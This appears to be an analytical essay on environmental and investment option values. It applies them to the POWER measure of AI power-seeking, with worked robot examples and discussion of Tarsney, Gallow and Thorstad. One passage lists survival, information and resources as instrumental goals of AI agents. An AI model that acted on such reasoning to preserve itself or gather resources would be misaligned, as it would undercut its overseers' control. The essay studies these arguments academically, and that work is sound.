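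In the valley, QOV + SOV is 30 and NPV is 20, so she should wait. If she left out the simple option value, she would compare 20 with 20 and think the timing made no difference. That would be a mistake because waiting gives up only the 10 she would earn in the first period, not the whole net present value. She can still expect 10 from going ahead later, even if she learns nothing.

The Dixit–Pindyck value leads to the same decision. The planner should wait if it is positive, and if it is zero she can use the ordinary rule and develop when net present value is positive. The $86 that Pindyck's widget firm gains by waiting is a Dixit–Pindyck value. A firm that postponed without learning the new price would expect $300 a year later, which is worth $273 today, so the factory's simple option value is $273. Its quasi-option value is $114. Allowing for rounding, the two add up to the $386 from waiting,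 which exceeds the net present value of $300.

In the valley example, waiting costs the planner the first period's earnings. In one of Traeger's own examples, the cost of waiting comes from discounting. A project costs 1 and then brings benefits of either 4 or 0, with equal probability, so its net present value is 1. If the firm waits, it multiplies both costs and benefits by a discount factor β, just as a learning agent discounts its rewards by γ. The simple option value is then β and the quasi-option value is β/2. The firm should wait if their sum, 1.5β, is greater than the 1 it would get by investing now, so β must be above two thirds. A less patient firm should invest at once, even though it would learn something by waiting.

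### Putting the values to use

Adding quasi-option value to the other benefits of preserving a valley, such as clean water and recreation, is a mistake if the analysis already allows for learning. The 30 from waiting already includes the 20 from learning, so adding another 20 would count it twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with the economist A. Myrick Freeman that quasi-option value is a result of a correct analysis, not an input to it. An analyst needs it only as a correction when she has replaced uncertain payoffs with their averages. Fisher and Hanemann fault Freeman for confusing it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. If developing the valley earned 25 immediately, preserving it would be worse by 5, but the quasi-option value would still be 20.

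Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, apply the correction to the wild relative of corn, using both realistic and invented figures. They assume that preserving the land has a 25 per cent chance of bringing any future benefit, up to $6.82 billion, and that developing it has a 90 per cent chance, up to $7 billion. The average future benefit is $3.11 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation. Even so, learning is worth $328 million to a planner who waits, so she should develop the land only if the immediate benefits of development exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million. The same comparison applies to the valley, where developing now brings an immediate benefit of 10 and learning is worth 20.

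Measurements from real decisions are rare. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost–benefit analysis, cites a study of forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but this effect mattered less than conventional questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for giving up a year of learning was more than 75 per cent of their average willingness to pay for improvements. But the survey sampled only 158 people, and such answers may not show how a planner should value learning.

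### Are the two main concepts the same?

Environmental economists and investment theorists developed their option values separately. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (working paper 1997, journal article 2000), Fisher argued that quasi-option value and the Dixit–Pindyck value are equivalent. He reasoned that a firm gains from postponing or learning only if it can do both. If the two values are equivalent, environmental economists could use the much larger body of results about investment and financial options.

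Fisher's proof starts from the Dixit–Pindyck formula but changes what happens to someone who doesn't invest now. Dixit and Pindyck compare the full opportunity with a choice between now and never. Fisher instead lets the planner decide again later on the basis of averages. In Traeger's notation, Fisher's difference is

max{Vˡ(1), Vˡ(0)} − max{Vᵖ(1), Vᵖ(0)}

Fisher then cancels the terms that appear in both halves, which leaves Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the quasi-option value. But this cancellation works only if leaving the valley alone is the better choice in both halves. In the valley example, leaving it alone is better with learning (30 against 20) but worse without learning (10 against 20). Fisher's difference is therefore 30 − 20 = 10, while the quasi-option value is 30 − 10 = 20.

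Mensink and Requate replied in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, published in a journal in 2005. They split the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", the planner's gain or loss from acting later instead of now if she learns nothing in the meantime. In the valley, the postponement value is Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(1), or 10 − 20 = −10. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 20 gives the correct Dixit–Pindyck value of 10.

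That formula is also limited because it assumes that the planner would develop at once if she had to choose between now and never. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, argue that Fisher overlooked the case where a planner who expects no information would invest at once, and that Mensink and Requate left out the case where she would hold off. In the second case, the two option values can be equal, provided that holding off without information is worth no more than never investing. The simple option value is then zero.

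Changing only what the valley earns in the first period shows how the two values come apart. The later payoffs remain 60 and −40.

| Earned at once | NPV | QOV | SOV | DPOV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −10 | 20 | 10 | 30 | Wait |
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | Wait |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | Wait |
| 25 | 35 | 20 | 10 | 0 | Develop now |

The Dixit–Pindyck value can be larger than the quasi-option value, equal to it or smaller. Traeger gives a formula that covers every row:

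DPOV = QOV + SOV − max{NPV, 0} − min{Vˡ(0) − Vˡ(1), 0}

The Dixit–Pindyck value is everything the planner gains by waiting, minus what she could have had from a now-or-never choice. The last term matters only when developing now is better than waiting. It keeps the value from falling below zero, since the planner doesn't have to use her option to wait. In the bottom row, for example, 20 + 10 − 35 is −5, and the last term adds 5 to bring the value to zero.

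*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reports that Fisher conceded in 2005 that the concepts are equal only in special cases. It also restates both in traders' terms. The Dixit–Pindyck value is an option's *time value*, the amount by which its price exceeds what the holder would get by exercising it now. In the SEC's example of the ABC call, the time value was 20 cents a share.

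The quasi-option value corresponds to the smaller of a call and a put on the later payoff. In the valley, the call is the right to take on the project in the second period, worth ½ × 60 = 30. The put is the right to hand the project and any loss to somebody else, worth ½ × 40 = 20. The average later payoff is positive, so the planner would go ahead without information, and learning helps her only by sparing her the loss, which is the value of the put. If the average were negative, she would stay out, and learning would help her only by revealing the good case, which is the value of the call.

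The finance paper concludes that quasi-option value has little practical use. As the table shows, it does not change when immediate earnings change, and it can't determine a decision unless the simple option value is added to it. Their sum is the value of the call. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is the easier guide to action, but finds the other two more informative about why waiting is worthwhile. Both approaches always lead to the same action, so the choice between them depends on what a person wants to know. The table's constant 20 is not a defect for someone who wants to know how much the arrival of information is worth, because the planner learns the same amount in every row.

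The terms are still easy to confuse. The OECD's chapter distinguishes quasi-option value from the Dixit–Pindyck concept and cites Traeger for the difference. But its preferred definition of quasi-option value is the expected value of waiting minus the value of developing now or preserving forever, whichever is higher. In the valley example, this gives 30 − 20 = 10, which is the Dixit–Pindyck value.

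### The value of information and partial development

Decision theorists usually measure the value of information by comparing the best a person can do with and without it. In the valley, a planner who will learn the payoff waits and expects 30, while one who won't learn it develops at once and expects 20. The information is therefore worth 10, half of the quasi-option value.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that quasi-option value is distinct from this overall value of information and always at least as large. Under quasi-option value, the planner waits whether or not she will learn anything. Under the overall value of information, she can also develop now. That alternative helps the uninformed planner at least as much as the informed one, so it cannot widen the gap between them.

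The finance paper objects that Hanemann's bound fails when the Dixit–Pindyck value exceeds the quasi-option value, as in the row where developing costs 20 at once. But the bound applies to the value of information, not the Dixit–Pindyck value. In that row, both planners would wait, the uninformed one expecting 10 and the informed one expecting 30. Information is therefore worth 20, equal to the quasi-option value, so the bound holds. The Dixit–Pindyck value is 30 because it also includes the gain from being able to act later rather than never.

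Hanemann notes that some of his conclusions need changing if the planner can develop part of the valley, rather than all or nothing. Suppose she develops the best sites first, so that a share q of the valley earns 40q − 20q² immediately. The later payoff is still 60 or −40 for the whole valley, and is proportional to the share developed. A planner who expects no information would develop everything now, for an expected total of 30. One who expects to learn would develop exactly half, for an expected total of 35. Past half, the immediate earnings from developing more land would not cover the expected loss from being unable to undo it.

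More than one quantity could now be called the quasi-option value. A tax on development, at a rate of 20 for the whole valley, would make the uninformed planner also stop at half. But once half the valley is developed, learning is worth only 10, because news can no longer affect that half. The overall value of information is 35 − 30 = 5. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, Graham-Tomasi (1985) proposed calling the tax a "quasi-option tax" and keeping "quasi-option value" for the change in net benefits, but in his 1993 paper he preferred to use "quasi-option value" for the tax. The two are equal when the choice is all-or-nothing and benefits are proportional, so the difference is easy to miss.

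Partial development also complicates the general advice to be cautious. Graham-Tomasi notes that better information need not lead to less development unless the model satisfies further conditions, though he proves that it does for a class of natural resource extraction problems. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, better information leads to less development in more cases than economists had recognised. This result holds if information becomes more valuable as the planner keeps more flexibility, but it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption between periods.

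### The older option value

Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" because environmental economists already used "option value" for something else. Burton Weisbrod introduced that earlier concept in 1964 as the extra value people attach to keeping a good available when they are unsure whether they will want it. Later economists defined it as the *option price* minus the *expected surplus*. The option price is the most a person would pay now to guarantee access to the good whatever happens. The expected surplus is the average of what access would be worth to her once she knows her situation.

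This older value comes from risk aversion and doesn't require anyone to learn anything or make a second decision. It can be negative. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is the square root of the sum of her income and the value to her of access to a nearby lake. Her income is 64, and there is an even chance that she will want to use the lake, in which case access is worth 36. Her expected surplus is 18. But she would pay at most 16.7 in advance, because she would lose the money even if she never used the lake. The option value is therefore 16.7 − 18 = −1.3.

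Suppose instead that her income is equally likely to be 100 or 36, and that she will use the lake only if she is poor. Access is then worth 28 to her, so the expected surplus is 14. Her option price is again 16.7, so the option value is +2.7. The lake now works as insurance because it helps her when her income is low.

Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, explains that the sign of the older option value depends on the person's aversion to risk and on how the benefits of the environment vary with her income and with how much she values extra money. For a planner who cares only about averages, the older option value is zero in both versions of the lake example, but the quasi-option value in the valley example is 20. The OECD's chapter leaves the older concept aside, partly because estimating it requires knowing people's preferences and partly because the evidence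 suggests that ignoring it causes no major errors.

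## Whether average attainable value is an option value

Quasi-option value measures what a planner gains by learning something before she chooses. Similarly, an artificial agent can gain by learning its goal before it chooses. This gain is one part of POWER, and under some goal distributions it is the only part that varies from state to state.

### The option premium

POWER is an average of maxima, and its formula is simpler if each option is written as shares of the agent's future time. From the junction of the robot's building, with γ at 0.9, the workshop route puts a tenth of the robot's discounted future in the hall and nine tenths in the workshop. The closet route puts all of it in the closet. If g stands for such a list of shares and r for the list of rewards, then

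POWER(s) = E[max g · r]

where the maximum runs over the options available from state s and E averages over goals. The maximum is inside the average, so the agent can pick a different option for each goal.

Now suppose the agent must commit to one option before it learns its goal. The best it can do is to choose the option with the highest average reward. This earns max g · E[r], where E[r] lists the average reward in each state. The *option premium* is the difference between the two:

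Option premium(s) = E[max g · r] − max g · E[r]

Like quasi-option value, the premium can't be negative. It is zero if one option is best for every possible goal, since learning the goal would then not change what the agent does.

Traeger's quasi-option value has the same form. In the valley example, a planner who waits expects 30 if she will learn the payoff and 10 if she won't, so the quasi-option value is 20. Replacing the unknown payoff with an unknown reward function, and the planner's two actions with the agent's options, gives the option premium. Turner and colleagues do not divide POWER this way, and Traeger does not discuss agents with unknown goals. The decomposition is a new calculation from their definitions.

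POWER is therefore not an option value in the economists' sense. Each of Traeger's option values is a difference between two values, whereas POWER corresponds to the 30, the total value of having waited. It equals what the best fixed plan would earn plus the option premium, just as the 30 is 10 plus 20.

Operations researchers use a similar quantity called the *expected value of perfect information*. Hamel and Löhne (2024), in *Multiple stage stochastic linear programming with multiple objectives*, describe it as the improvement a person could expect from making her first decision after learning the random data instead of before. In the valley, this was less than the quasi-option value, because a planner who expected no news could still develop at once. An agent that is already in state s has the same options whether or not it knows its goal, so the two quantities are equal for that agent.

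### Where POWER and the premium disagree

With independent uniform rewards, the average reward is 1/2 in every state. The shares in any option add up to 1, so every fixed plan earns 1/2 on average, and the premium is POWER minus 1/2. The premium is 0 in a terminal state, where the agent has no choices, and 1/6 where the agent can settle in either of two states.

POWER and the premium rank states identically in this case because they differ by a constant. This also holds for any goal distribution that gives every state the same average reward, including every distribution that stays unchanged when rewards are reshuffled among the states.

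POWER and the premium can diverge when average rewards differ. For instance, if the robot's only possible goal is the closet, the closet has the greatest possible POWER, but the premium is zero everywhere because the robot has nothing to learn.

A less extreme goal distribution can make the two measures rank states in opposite orders. Suppose the robot earns one point per step in only one room, which is the closet with probability 80 per cent and the workshop or the garage with probability 10 per cent each. The table compares this case with two earlier ones. Each entry gives POWER as the value of the best fixed plan plus the option premium, and the sums may not be exact because of rounding.

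| State | Independent uniform rewards | Three goals, equally likely | Closet goal 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.73 = 0.50 + 0.23 | 0.93 = 0.33 + 0.60 | 0.98 = 0.80 + 0.18 |
| Hall | 0.67 = 0.50 + 0.17 | 0.67 = 0.33 + 0.33 | 0.20 = 0.10 + 0.10 |
| Workshop | 0.50 = 0.50 + 0 | 0.33 = 0.33 + 0 | 0.10 = 0.10 + 0 |
| Closet | 0.50 = 0.50 + 0 | 0.33 = 0.33 + 0 | 0.80 = 0.80 + 0 |

In the last column, the closet has four times the POWER of the hall, but only the hall has a premium.

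It isn't obvious whether average attainable value or the premium better measures power. A robot locked in the closet has an average attainable value of 0.80 only because the closet happens to suit most of the goals it might have. Its premium is zero because it can't do anything except stay there. If power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, the premium seems to be the better measure.

However, the premium also shrinks as people find out more about the robot. If they learn that its goal is the workshop, the premium in the hall drops to zero, even though the robot can still go through either door. It would be strange to say that the robot lost power because somebody read its instructions. The premium measures how much the choice of door depends on something still unknown, which is only loosely related to what the robot can do.

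Unlike the premium, POWER also depends on the zero point of reward. Adding one point to the reward in every state, for every goal, raises POWER by one everywhere but changes neither the premium nor the agent's behaviour. A POWER figure therefore means little on its own, although differences in POWER between states stay the same.

### Kreps's theorem

The same formula appears in the economics of choice, where it was derived in the opposite direction. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who first chooses a set of things and later picks one from it. The standard example is a diner who books a restaurant now and orders when she gets there.

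If a diner knew exactly what she would want, she would judge each menu by its best dish. She would then value a restaurant serving steak and salad no more than the better of two restaurants that each served only one of them. If she strictly prefers the restaurant with both to either of the others, she must be unsure what she will want.

Kreps showed that this inference holds quite generally. Suppose that the diner can rank all menus consistently and that she never thinks a menu worse for having more dishes. Suppose also that if adding certain dishes to a menu is no improvement, then adding them to a longer version of that menu is no improvement either. She will then choose as if she had a list of possible future tastes and valued each menu by

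V(menu) = Σ max U(dish, taste)

where the maximum runs over the dishes on the menu and the sum runs over the tastes. The theorem does not assume that she has such a list in mind. Kreps derives the list from her choices.

In the robot's case, the menu is the set of options available from a state, and each possible taste is a reward function. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) is an even closer match because it allows menus of lotteries over dishes. The shares of time an option spends in each state add up to 1, like the probabilities in a lottery, and the option's value is the average of its rewards weighted by those shares. POWER therefore has exactly the form of the paper's additive representation. However, Turner and colleagues start from a distribution over goals and derive a ranking of states, while Kreps starts from a ranking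 of menus and derives the tastes behind it.

That difference suggests testing whether an economist could work out a person's goals from how she ranks positions by the power they give. In Kreps's original setting, the economist could not. Dekel and colleagues give the example of a person who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one, when there are only three dishes, say steak, salad and soup. One explanation is that she has three possible tastes, one for each dish, where the favourite is worth 2 and the others are worth 1 each. Summed over the three tastes, menus of one, two and three dishes are then worth 4, 5 and 6.

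Another explanation is that each taste values the three dishes at 2, 1 and 0, with a different ranking for each taste: steak, soup, salad; salad, steak, soup; and soup, salad, steak. Menus of one, two and three dishes are now worth 3, 5 and 6, so longer menus are still better. The two lists of tastes have no taste in common, yet they predict the same choices between menus.

Adding lotteries to menus can distinguish the two lists. Suppose a menu offers steak or a coin toss between salad and soup, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between steak and salad. The menu's value stays at 5 under the first list but rises from 4.5 to 5 under the second, because a diner who ranks salad first, steak second and soup last would order the new coin toss. Dekel and colleagues prove that choices between menus of lotteries uniquely determine a finite list of tastes, provided that the diner values lotteries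 by expected utility under every future taste.

POWER by definition satisfies one of Kreps's conditions, that extra options never make a menu worse, but not everyone's preferences do. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a doctor who expects others to judge her decisions in hindsight. Adding an experimental treatment raises the expected benefit to her patient from 6 to 6.5, but it also raises the average gap between the treatment she chooses and the one that turns out best from 2 to 3.5. If she minds each unit of that gap more than a third as much as she values a unit of benefit, she would rather not have the experimental treatment available. A measure like POWER overstates what the extra option is worth to people in her position.

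### A goal's probability and its reward scale

A ranking of menus can determine which tastes are possible, but not how likely they are. A taste can matter because the diner will probably have it, or because she would care a lot about her meal if she did. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, show that choices between menus cannot distinguish these explanations. If we double all the differences in utility under one taste and halve its probability relative to the others, the ranking of menus stays the same.

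The robot's building has the same problem. In the last column of the table, the closet goal had a probability of 80 per cent and every goal gave one point a step. If the three goals were instead equally likely, but the closet goal gave 2.4 points a step and the other two gave 0.3 each, multiplying probability by reward would still give 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so every POWER and every premium in the column would stay the same. A reader who saw only these figures could not tell whether the closet was a likely goal or a high-reward one.

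Watching a single agent would not settle this either. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by eight does not change its behaviour. Its behaviour therefore shows which states it prefers and how it trades them off, but not how one point of its reward compares with a point for an agent with a different goal. Averaging across goals requires choosing an exchange rate between their rewards. Drawing all rewards from the range 0 to 1 sets that rate by convention.

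Economists have proposed several ways to find the exchange rate for a person.

- Ahn and Sarver also observe what she orders. If she has steak on four visits out of five, her taste for steak has a probability of 80 per cent, and her choices between menus then reveal how much each taste matters to her. This works only if she anticipates her tastes correctly. An extra dish must make a menu better for her whenever she sometimes orders it for reasons other than a tie, and only if she sometimes orders it.
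- Dekel and colleagues suggest using money as a yardstick. If the diner knows that she will value money in the same way whatever she feels like eating, the amount she would pay for a dish under each taste puts all her tastes on one scale.
- Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, lets her choice of menu depend on outside information. A diner might, for example, book differently after hearing a weather forecast.

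All three methods require someone to compare menus before she knows which taste she will have. An agent with a settled goal never makes this comparison. Observing a thousand such agents could show how common each goal is, but not how much weight to give a point under each goal.

### Whose uncertainty the average describes

An agent that knows its goal does not face the uncertainty that the option premium depends on. If the robot wants to be in the closet, the door to the hall is worth nothing to it. The valley planner, by contrast, benefits from waiting because she herself doesn't know the payoff.

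Turner and colleagues say that the goal distribution can represent "our prior beliefs" about the agent's reward function. For example, engineers may deploy a system without knowing the exact form of its intrinsic motivation. Tarsney likewise uses randomly generated goals to represent a predictor's ignorance, so in both cases the uncertainty is the observer's.

This affects what we should expect agents to do. Suppose the workshop, garage and closet goals are equally likely. If many robots start at the junction, each knowing its own goal, a third will go to the closet and two thirds to the hall. But a robot that will learn its goal only after one step will always go to the hall. The closet is worth 1/3 to this robot, while the hall is worth 0.6, because there is a two in three chance that the goal will be beyond the hall, and reaching that room uses up a tenth of the robot's future time.

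The robot that doesn't know its goal is keeping its options open in the economists' sense, unlike the robots that know their goals. Those that know their goals and enter the hall do so because what they want is on the other side, and they have no use for the second door. They don't value flexibility, although an observer who saw most of the robots enter the hall might conclude that they do.

One reply is that the premium can belong to somebody other than the robot. Suppose its owner parks it overnight and will give it a job in the morning, but doesn't know yet which of the three rooms she will need it in. She can expect 0.93 points a step if she parks it at the junction and 0.33 if she parks it in the closet. Because she is the one who will learn the goal, the robot's position is a real option that she holds.

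Some people are also unsure about their goals. Hamel and Löhne discuss a newspaper seller who wants both money and free time, and who may weigh them differently after she has bought her stock for the day. She pays €3 for each copy of one paper and gets only €1 back if she doesn't sell it. The other paper costs her €2 a copy, and she can return unsold copies for a full refund. If she stocks the second paper, she can go home early without losing money on unsold copies.

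An agent with a settled goal can also hold options of its own if it is unsure about the world. Consider a robot that wants only to sit beside a charger, which is equally likely to be in the workshop, the garage or the closet. The middle column of the table applies exactly, but now the robot itself faces the uncertainty. Its option value depends on the probabilities of where the charger might be, whereas its POWER depends on the probabilities of which goals robots might have, and there is no reason to expect the two to match. The robot can therefore have a large option value where its POWER is low, or the reverse.

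The objection limits what the result means, but it does not show that the formula is wrong. POWER is the value of a position that includes a genuine option if an owner will choose the goal later. If an observer is instead guessing at a goal the agent already has, POWER is a forecast of how well the agent could do. In that case the "best fixed plan" is only a benchmark, since nobody has to follow a plan chosen without knowing the goal.

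### Is it trivial that power is useful?

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* raises a different worry. If power means being able to pursue your ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then it is obviously useful, and Gallow thinks this makes the claim that power is useful uninteresting. Tarsney notes that this definition concerns the particular ends an agent has, while measures such as POWER cover many possible goals. Still, something similar is true of POWER. Giving an agent more options without taking any away can never reduce the best it can do for any goal, so it can never reduce the average of those bests.

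Tarsney accepts that some of his results are elementary. He represents an agent's position by the set of lotteries over outcomes that the agent could bring about. In the simplest case, one position gives more power than another if its set contains all of the other's set and more. An agent with randomly generated goals is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. In a more demanding case, the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as it might if the agent had more of some all-purpose resource. Almost any agent would then choose the larger set.

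He gives two reasons to care about these results anyway. One is that an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position may also give something up or take risks to get it. In the more demanding case, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome for the extra power.

The option premium helps determine how large a risk is worth taking. Suppose rewards are independent and uniform, and the robot's owner will learn them only after she has placed it. She can put it safely in the workshop, which is worth 1/2, or try to put it in the hall, which is worth 2/3, and risk destroying it and earning nothing. She should try for the hall if the chance of destroying the robot is below one in four. An extra door obviously can't hurt her, but it takes a calculation to show that she should accept a 20 per cent chance of losing the robot to get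 one. Similarly, everybody agrees that a financial option is worth at least zero, and the difficulty is working out its price.

Tarsney's other reason is that the results cover several more specific goals that writers on AI risk have discussed.

- **Survival.** A destroyed agent can bring about only what happens without it. A surviving agent could usually bring about the same thing by doing nothing, and it has other options too.
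- **Information.** An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have done anyway, so it loses no options by learning. This is closely related to a theorem of I. J. Good, which says that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility.
- **Resources.** Money, energy and computing power can make an agent better at many things. Tarsney considers this case weaker, because it is a considerable idealisation to suppose that they help with every possible end.

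These arguments rebut the objection that the results are uninteresting, but they apply to few real choices. As Tarsney says, most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open, so one set of options rarely contains another. Even in the robot's building, the closet provides an option that the hall does not. The two can still be compared using POWER, but only relative to a goal distribution.

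Gallow's argument is stronger here. Thorstad takes Gallow to have shown that establishing that agents will seek power in a problematic sense requires more substantive assumptions about what they are like and what motivates them. Gallow does find that randomly chosen desires favour some kinds of choice, including those that leave less to chance and those that preserve the agent's present desires. But preferring to leave less to chance is not the same as preferring to have more options. For example, the closet leaves nothing to chance, and a robot that is content there has no reason to want the hall.

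## Volatility and the spread of possible goals

In Pindyck's widget example, next year's price was $100 plus or minus $50. Suppose the swing were $75 instead, making the price either $175 or $25. The average is still $100, so building the factory now is still worth $300. But a firm that waits would make $1,125 in the good case instead of $850, and in the bad case it would still build nothing and lose nothing. Waiting is therefore worth half of $1,125, discounted by one year, which is $511 instead of $386.

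Volatility is the spread of the uncertain quantity on which an option's payoff depends. More volatility helps the holder, as with the call on ABC shares, because the holder keeps the upside and can decline the downside. The holder does not have to enjoy risk for this to be true, since Pindyck points out that it applies even to a firm that cares only about averages.

As in the valley example, extra spread adds value only if it could change the decision. If the price rose or fell by only $25, the factory would be worth building either way. The swing has to exceed about $27 to add any value.

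Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, proves a more general version for a firm considering an AI system. The firm can deploy the system now, wait to see how much the technology improves, or pay for a small pilot and decide later. If the technology's future quality becomes more uncertain but its average stays the same, waiting and piloting never become less valuable. They become more valuable if the extra spread reaches both sides of the point where deployment becomes worthwhile. The value of deploying now doesn't change, because it is linear in quality and the better and worse cases cancel out. Uncertainty can therefore justify paying for a pilot instead of simply waiting.

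### The Dixit–Pindyck threshold

In the widget example, all the uncertainty ends after a year. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) studies a firm that can wait as long as it likes while the project's value keeps changing at random. In the version that Pindyck works through, the firm can pay a fixed cost I at any time to get a project worth V, and it cannot undo the investment. The project's volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V. The project's owner earns a fraction δ of V as income each year, called the payout rate, much as the owner of an apartment building collects rent. A firm that waits gives up this income.

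If the interest rate is r, the firm should invest as soon as V reaches

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

where

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²)

When r and δ are both 4 per cent, the terms in r − δ disappear and β = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 0.08/σ²). At a volatility of 20 per cent, β is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40 per cent, β is about 1.37 and the project must be worth about 3.7 times its cost.

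Until V reaches the threshold, the option to invest is worth (V* − I) × (V/V*)^β. The last column of the table gives this value for a project that is currently worth exactly what it costs.

| Volatility | β | Value at which to invest | Value of the option when V = I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.42 × cost | 0.13 × cost |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.00 × cost | 0.25 × cost |
| 30% | 1.57 | 2.76 × cost | 0.36 × cost |
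| 40% | 1.37 | 3.73 × cost | 0.45 × cost |

Pindyck calls volatilities of 20 and 30 per cent conservative for many projects. McDonald and Siegel likewise find that, under plausible assumptions, a firm should hold off until a project's benefits are double what it costs.

Higher volatility makes the option more valuable but also makes its holder slower to use it. Pindyck thinks this helps to explain why oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases in the mid-1980s but spent less on developing them. Oil prices fell in that period but became harder to predict. A higher payout rate has the opposite effect because it makes waiting more expensive. At 20 per cent volatility, raising the payout rate from 4 to 8 per cent lowers the threshold for investing from 2 to 1.39 times the cost. If the payout rate were zero, the firm would never invest.

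A wider spread of possible goals raises an agent's POWER for the same reason that volatility raises the value of an option. But a wider spread does not make the agent slower to act, because an agent that knows its goal has no reason to wait. The parked robot's owner is more like the firm, because the owner learns the robot's job later.

### A wider goal distribution

Suppose an agent can go to any of n outcomes in one step and stay there. The reward in each is an independent draw, uniform within w of 1/2. The highest of n draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). Here the draws start at 1/2 − w and cover a range of 2w, so the highest averages 1/2 − w + 2w × n/(n + 1), which simplifies to

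E[max] = 1/2 + w(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is the agent's POWER, and the second term is its option premium. The premium is proportional to w.

| Outcomes | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 1.32 |

The world is the same in all three columns, and so is the agents' behavior, since rescaling an agent's rewards does not change its choices. Yet an agent with three outcomes to choose from has a POWER of 0.55 in one column and 1 in another.

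If outcomes have different average rewards, w can change which state has more POWER. Suppose the closet in the robot's building has an average reward of 0.6, while the workshop and the garage each average 0.5. The robot has no choices in the closet, so its POWER there is 0.6 for any w. In the hall, it can choose between the workshop and the garage, so its POWER is 0.5 + w/3. The hall therefore has more POWER than the closet only if w is greater than 0.3.

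If the goal distribution describes an observer's beliefs, as it does for Thorstad, w can grow because the observer becomes less sure how much the agent cares about each room. The agent's measured power then rises, even though neither the agent nor the building has changed.

### Correlated rewards

The formula above requires independent rewards, but an agent that likes one outcome will often like similar ones. Any part of the reward that all the outcomes share doesn't affect the choice between them, so it adds nothing to the premium.

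This is easiest to calculate for normally distributed rewards. If each has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, then

E[max] = μ + σ√(1 − ρ) × m(n)

where m(n) is the average of the highest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. A correlation of 0.75 halves the premium, and a correlation of 1 removes it. With two outcomes and a correlation of −1, so that whatever makes one outcome better makes the other worse, the premium is 41 per cent larger than with independent rewards.

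Correlation between rewards largely resolves the problem raised by Thorstad's Dreamland example, in which an agent can only count sheep in one of 99 states. With independent uniform rewards, Dreamland had a POWER of 0.99. If 90 per cent of each state's reward instead comes from a single draw shared by all 99 states, and 10 per cent from a separate draw for each state, its POWER falls to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.99, or 0.55. A place with two unrelated outcomes has more, at 0.67. The theorem about copies of options still holds, because it also counts reshuffled goal distributions in which other states resemble each other. But someone who believes that sheep-counting states are much alike has no reason to give those reshuffled distributions equal weight.

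Rewards can also be correlated across goals, if agents with different goals agree about which outcomes are good. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2025) studies a similar question about shoppers. In its model, an item's value to a shopper combines its quality, which is the same for everyone, with how well it suits her. She learns only about quality from a public ranking, but about both from a personal recommendation.

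Suppose quality and personal fit vary by the same amount, there are very many items, and any number of shoppers can choose the same one. If personal fit has a weight of 20 per cent, a shopper who sees only the ranking gets 97 per cent of the gain she would get with full information. If it has a weight of 80 per cent, she gets only 24 per cent. For an agent, quality corresponds to an outcome's average reward across goals, and the extra gain from a personal recommendation corresponds to the option premium. When most possible goals favour the same outcomes, an agent that can reach those outcomes has a lot of POWER but a small premium.

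### Bounded, normal and heavy-tailed rewards

When there are many outcomes, the premium depends on the shape of the reward distribution as well as its standard deviation, and especially on how often very high rewards occur. The next table gives the expected highest reward among n independent outcomes for four distributions, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last is a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail. At large distances above the minimum, the chance of a higher reward falls roughly as the inverse cube of the distance, much more slowly than in a normal distribution.

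| Outcomes | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.67 |
| 100 | 1.70 | 2.51 | 4.19 | 5.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 13.91 |

The heavy-tailed distribution gives the smallest premium with two outcomes but by far the largest with 1,000, about eight times the premium under the uniform distribution.

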